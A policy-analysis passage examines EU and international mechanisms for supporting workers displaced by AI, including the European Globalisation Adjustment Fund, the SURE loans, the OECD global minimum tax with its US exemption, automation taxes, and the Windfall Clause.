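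Only national governments can apply to the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund (EGF), usually after at least 200 people have lost their jobs within four months at one company and its suppliers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve each case separately. The EU then pays between 60 and 85 per cent of the cost, depending on the country. Between 2021 and 2024 the money took an average of five and a half months to arrive, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)* (2025). Sixteen governments still found the process too long or too complicated.

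Until 2021 a government also had to show that globalisation or a financial crisis had caused the layoffs. This was hard because a factory may close due to cheap imports, an ageing product and poor management all at once. AI would make it harder, because an employer can blame software for cuts it wanted anyway, or avoid mentioning software to escape criticism. In 2021 the EU dropped the requirement and lowered the threshold from 500 workers to 200. The Commission thinks the fund now suits job losses from AI. The law, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026), lists automation among the causes of layoffs that the fund should address.

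If the company with 300 support staff were in the EU and replaced them all at once, its government could therefore apply to the fund without proving that AI caused the layoffs. The government could not apply if the company left those jobs empty as people resigned, and the fund does not help graduates who were never hired.

So far the fund has mostly helped workers from factories, warehouses and shops. The European Commission's *The activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)* (2025) covers seven applications from 2023 and 2024. Governments attributed the job losses in five of them to a company's financial crisis, in one to trade, and in one to overcapacity in paper-making and falling demand for panel radiators. None cited AI, although the broad label "corporate crisis" could cover some job losses caused by automation.

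### What one case cost

Audi closed its Brussels plant in 2025 after poor sales of the only model it made there, an electric car. Audi and five suppliers dismissed 3,414 people, all of whom Belgium hoped to help. The European Commission's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2026) sets out the budget, from which the cost per worker follows:

| | Total | Per worker |
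|---|---|---|
| EU contribution (85 per cent) | €7,527,625 | €2,205 |
| Belgian employment services | €1,328,405 | €389 |
| Whole package | €8,856,030 | €2,594 |

A worker who returns to full-time study can receive €350 a month, so the €2,594 budgeted per person would cover about seven months of the allowance and leave almost nothing for teaching. Someone who starts a business can receive up to €15,000. The budget is sufficient only because most people choose cheaper help, such as coaching or a short course. At the same cost per person, a package for the 300 support staff would cost about €778,000.

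The European Parliament approved the Audi money by 593 votes to 55, with 9 abstentions, according to its *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*. But Belgium had applied only in September 2025, several months after most of the dismissals, and the Commission did not propose payment until January 2026. Belgium could start the measures earlier and claim the cost back, but a poorer government might not have the cash to do that.

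### How many people found work

The Commission's report on 2023 and 2024 includes results from 11 older cases. Of the 5,313 people helped, 64 per cent had a job when the measures ended. Almost a third of the total were Estonian tourism workers, 85 per cent of whom were in work. Without them, the rate is about 54 per cent. The mid-term evaluation found a rate of around 50 per cent in the first seven cases under the 2021 rules.

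The Commission's publicity emphasised the share of people who had found work within 18 months, as EU Reporter's *European Globalization Adjustment Fund (EGF)* (2025) shows. That share was 81 per cent in the four cases with 18-month data, ranging from 86 per cent among the Estonians to 47 per cent among German foundry workers. The Commission warns that these figures are incomplete and not representative.

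Even complete figures would not show how many jobs the fund was responsible for, because many people would have found work without it and the cases have no comparison group. In the Commission's surveys, those who had found work as employees were evenly split on whether the support had helped them get their current job. Pay had fallen for 41 per cent and was the same or better for 46 per cent. Those who answered the surveys may also differ from those who did not.

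Governments often fail to spend the money they receive. In five cases that the Commission closed in 2023 and 2024, they returned €14.2 million of the €18.6 million they had received, because some workers had found jobs themselves or retired and some governments had asked for too much as a precaution. These cases are extreme. In the seven newer cases in the evaluation, governments spent 63 per cent of their money on average.

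### A fund too small for AI

From 2007 to early 2026, the fund paid out €727 million for about 181,000 people, or around €4,000 each, according to The Brussels Times' *Former Audi Brussels workers to get €7.5 million from EU*. The EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million at 2018 prices to €30 million for 2024 to 2027, partly to free money for Ukraine. If AI displaced 100,000 Europeans in a year, giving each of them what the EU contributed per worker in the Audi case would cost about €220 million, more than six times the ceiling even after adjusting for inflation.

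The May 2026 amendment lets companies seek help before anyone has left. An employer that plans at least 200 redundancies can ask its government to apply for money to retrain the staff for other jobs, inside the company or elsewhere. The government must pass on every complete request, and the company pays the share that would normally fall to the state. The EU contributes at most €4 million per company in each country per year. The law also reserves 40 per cent of the budget, at least until the end of June, for people who have already lost their jobs, so about five companies claiming the maximum could use up the rest.

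Early retraining makes sense when an employer knows months in advance that software will take over a department. But the amendment does not require the company to be in financial difficulty, so a profitable firm could automate its customer support and have the EU pay most of the cost of retraining the staff it no longer wants. The subsidy is limited because the fund cannot by law pay for anything an employer already owes under national law or a collective agreement. However, if a government abolished an employer's duty to retrain, the fund could cover more. The fund pays a little over €2,000 a worker, which is hardly a reason to weaken national law, but a much larger payment could be.

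The amending law lists unequal competition from countries with weaker labour rights as one reason for supporting European companies and workers. But the fund does not require applicant governments to keep their dismissal rules, so it covers a small part of the cost of layoffs without discouraging a race to the bottom.

The fund's legal basis ends in 2027, and the Commission has proposed no successor. Begg, Crichton-Miller and Kerneïs (2026) explain in *Mapping and analysing the support to employment and social policies*, a study for the European Parliament, that the 2028 to 2034 budget would put most social spending into broad national plans. At least 14 per cent of each plan, excluding farm subsidies and a separate climate fund, would have to go to social objectives. They estimate that social grants would fall from about 12.5 to 7.8 per cent of the EU budget. National plans could pay for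 retraining more quickly than a fund that needs a vote on every case, but support for displaced workers would have to compete with spending on roads, farms and defence.

### SURE: loans to keep people in their jobs

In 2020 the EU created SURE, a temporary programme of loans to governments. It mainly financed short-time work schemes, in which an employer cuts people's hours instead of dismissing them and the state replaces part of the lost pay. The European Commission's *SURE* puts total lending at €98.4 billion to 19 countries by the end of 2022. Italy, Spain and Poland together received about €60 billion of this.

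The Commission borrowed the money by selling bonds that run for 5 to 30 years, then lent it to governments on the same terms. All the member states guaranteed the loans in proportion to the size of their economies. Investors charge the EU less interest than they charge some of its members, and the Commission estimates that this saved the borrowers €9 billion. Countries shared only that part of the cost, about 9 per cent of the sum lent, and each borrower has to repay the rest itself.

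SURE was quick by EU standards. The Commission proposed it in April 2020, governments approved it in May, and the first money arrived in October. In its first year, the schemes it supported covered around 31.5 million people, almost a third of workers in the borrowing countries.

The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of the European instrument for temporary Support* (2025) estimates that the schemes saved between 1.03 and 1.62 million jobs in 2020, or three to five for every hundred people covered. The estimate compares the actual rise in unemployment with the rise expected from the collapse in output, based on the usual relationship between economic growth and unemployment. The evaluation considers the result cautious. Agence Europe's *Eurofound confirms that nearly 27 million jobs were saved during pandemic* reports a much higher figure from the EU agency Eurofound,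 26.9 million jobs safeguarded across the EU in 2020 and 2021. That figure is so close to the number of people covered by the schemes that it probably includes many jobs that would have survived without them.

Both figures describe the effect of national schemes, which governments might have run anyway with more expensive loans. The evaluation could not measure what SURE itself added. The European Court of Auditors' *Support to mitigate Unemployment Risks in an Emergency (SURE)* (2022) had earlier praised the programme's speed but also found it hard to know how many jobs it had saved.

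SURE is a poor model for AI displacement even if it worked well in the pandemic. Short-time work pays a waiter to stay with a restaurant that will reopen, but it would only postpone the dismissal of a translator whose work software has taken over for good. According to the evaluation, the programme had few side effects largely because the crisis was short. In May 2026, the EU barred the adjustment fund from paying for short-time work, reasoning that such schemes deal with jobs that are suspended, not displaced.

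Cheap EU loans could still pay for retraining or longer unemployment benefits. A government can repay a pandemic loan as its economy recovers, but if AI permanently reduced its tax receipts, it might not have the income to repay a new loan. It would need grants, which are harder to agree on because richer members do not get the money back.

### A tax floor that countries want to join

Governments also undercut each other on company tax. To limit this, more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first to apply the rules, in 2024.

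Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. The group owes €5 million there, €10 million short of the minimum. Three rules decide who collects the difference:

1. The low-tax country can collect the €10 million itself.
2. If it does not, France can.
3. If France does not either, other countries where the group operates can.

The group pays €15 million whatever happens, so the 5 per cent rate no longer attracts it and only gives €10 million to another country's treasury. The low-tax country does better by collecting that money itself, whether or not it trusts other governments. Countries that enforce this floor raise revenue by doing so, whereas trade penalties can be costly for the country that imposes them. A country that stays out gains little. Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had all competed on low tax, introduced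 top-up taxes of their own.

The minimum tax is weakened by an exemption for profits equal to a percentage of each group's local payroll and physical assets, so countries can still use low taxes to attract factories and offices. The exemption also works as a very small tax on automation, because cutting payroll shrinks it. It will eventually cover 5 per cent of payroll. In a country with no company tax, replacing an employee who earns €50,000 would then make another €2,500 of profit subject to the top-up tax and cost the company €375 a year. In the model of excess automation discussed earlier, the tax needed was 30 per cent of the wage, or €15,000.

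In 2024 the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 per cent of global company tax revenue. The forecast assumed wide adoption and predates a large exception for American companies. Companies' first returns, for 2024, were not due until the end of June 2026.

### The exception for American companies

The United States never adopted the OECD rules. In 2025 Congress considered punitive taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American groups, then dropped the idea when the G7 governments agreed to an exemption. The countries in the wider OECD negotiations adopted the exemption in January 2026. A low-tax country can still collect its own top-up tax from an American group, but if it chooses not to, France and other countries can no longer collect the difference.

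The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but lets companies average their tax rates across countries. An American group that earns $100 million in a country with a 5 per cent rate and $100 million in one with a 25 per cent rate pays 15 per cent overall. It would normally owe nothing more under the American rules, whereas under the OECD rules it would owe another $10 million on its profits in the first country. A government can therefore regain some of the advantage of undercutting other countries' tax rates, at least with American groups that pay higher taxes elsewhere.

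Defenders of the arrangement say it saved the minimum tax from a trade conflict that could have destroyed it. They may be right, since groups from other countries remain subject to all three rules. But the tax depends on home countries to collect the shortfall, so it is weakest where a powerful home country refuses. This is a serious gap for AI because American companies own many of the leading models.

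### Could the same method protect workers or tax automation?

A top-up could in principle apply to severance pay, since that is also a sum of money. Suppose countries agreed on a minimum of $2,000 for each worker with a set length of service, and a contractor's home country required only $500. If the contractor dismissed 300 of these workers, the shortfall would be $450,000. The country where the contractor's largest client is based could charge the client that amount. The contractor's government would then have a reason to raise its own requirement, so that the money went to its workers rather than to a foreign treasury.

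This would avoid having to prove that a government had weakened its law to attract trade. But a client may have no record of whom its contractor dismissed, whereas profits appear in accounts that tax authorities already audit. Developing countries would also see the charge as a tariff on cheap labour. It would raise the cost of employing people but not the cost of software, so some clients would automate sooner. The method would not work for collective labour rights, because nobody can calculate the dollar value of a missing right to strike.

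A coordinated tax on automation would at least push firms in the other direction. With a common minimum rate, if one country charged nothing, others would collect the tax from the same corporate group, so the group would have no tax reason to move automated work there. But every country would first have to count automated tasks in the same way. Accountants still disagree about how to define profit after centuries of work, and no comparable definition exists for a task that a person would otherwise have done.

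Governments could avoid the count by taxing purchases of AI services where the customer is based, as many already do through value added tax on foreign software and films. A bank in Chicago would then pay the same tax whether its AI supplier was in California or Singapore. But the tax would fall just as heavily on AI that helps a call-centre worker do the job better as on AI that replaces the worker. It would also slow useful adoption, and consumers would pay part of the tax. The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017, after opponents argued that it would hurt competitiveness and jobs.

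Such a tax would also send the revenue to the wrong country. If the Chicago bank replaces its contractor in Manila, the United States collects the tax even though the workers who lost their jobs are in the Philippines.

### Countries with little income support

The ILO estimated in 2024 that low- and middle-income countries would need another $1.4 trillion a year, or 3.3 per cent of their combined GDP, to give everyone basic health care and a minimum income in childhood, unemployment, maternity, disability and old age. For low-income countries alone the gap was $308.5 billion, or 52.3 per cent of GDP, which is more than any plausible domestic tax increase could raise. However, these sums are the cost of a complete system, and most of the need is unrelated to AI.

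Supporting only outsourced workers would cost far less. If AI displaced a tenth of the Philippine outsourcing industry's 1.9 million workers and each received $300 a month for six months, the cost would be about $342 million. The Philippines could probably afford that once, though not year after year while export earnings were falling. A poorer country with a younger industry might not be able to afford it at all.

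In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. The money would come from voluntary contributions, including from technology companies. The fund might help a country build an AI industry, but it would not pay benefits to people who lose their jobs.

An older proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), is for AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output, 1 per cent on the next band, and much higher rates above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, which puts the threshold at about $120 billion. A company that made $200 billion in a year would owe 1 per cent of the remaining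 $80 billion, or about $800 million. That would pay for the Philippine example twice over but cover less than a thousandth of the ILO's gap.

Companies give up little by promising to share huge profits while those profits are only a possibility, which is the best argument for asking early. It is also why the promise may not last, since shareholders could challenge it once the profits were real. A company could also move its profits into a business that had promised nothing. More fundamentally, AI can displace workers without making anyone extraordinarily rich. If competition drives down the price of AI services, the gains go to the businesses that buy them and to those businesses' customers, and the fund stays empty even as call centres close. A tax on AI purchases would still raise money, but governments would have to agree to send some of it abroad.

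Any such fund would also need payout rules. The European fund's experience is a reason not to require a worker in Manila to prove that AI caused a dismissal. A threshold of 200 layoffs is easier to check, but it would exclude the freelancers who have lost the most work so far. Payments through national benefit systems would reach more people, though governments might use the money to replace their own spending.

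Donors could guard against this by paying only governments that kept their existing benefits and dismissal rules. Governments would then gain money by keeping labour protection, much as Cambodia once earned a larger export quota by improving factory conditions. But if a government broke the conditions, donors would have to choose between paying it anyway and cutting off workers who had no say in its decision.
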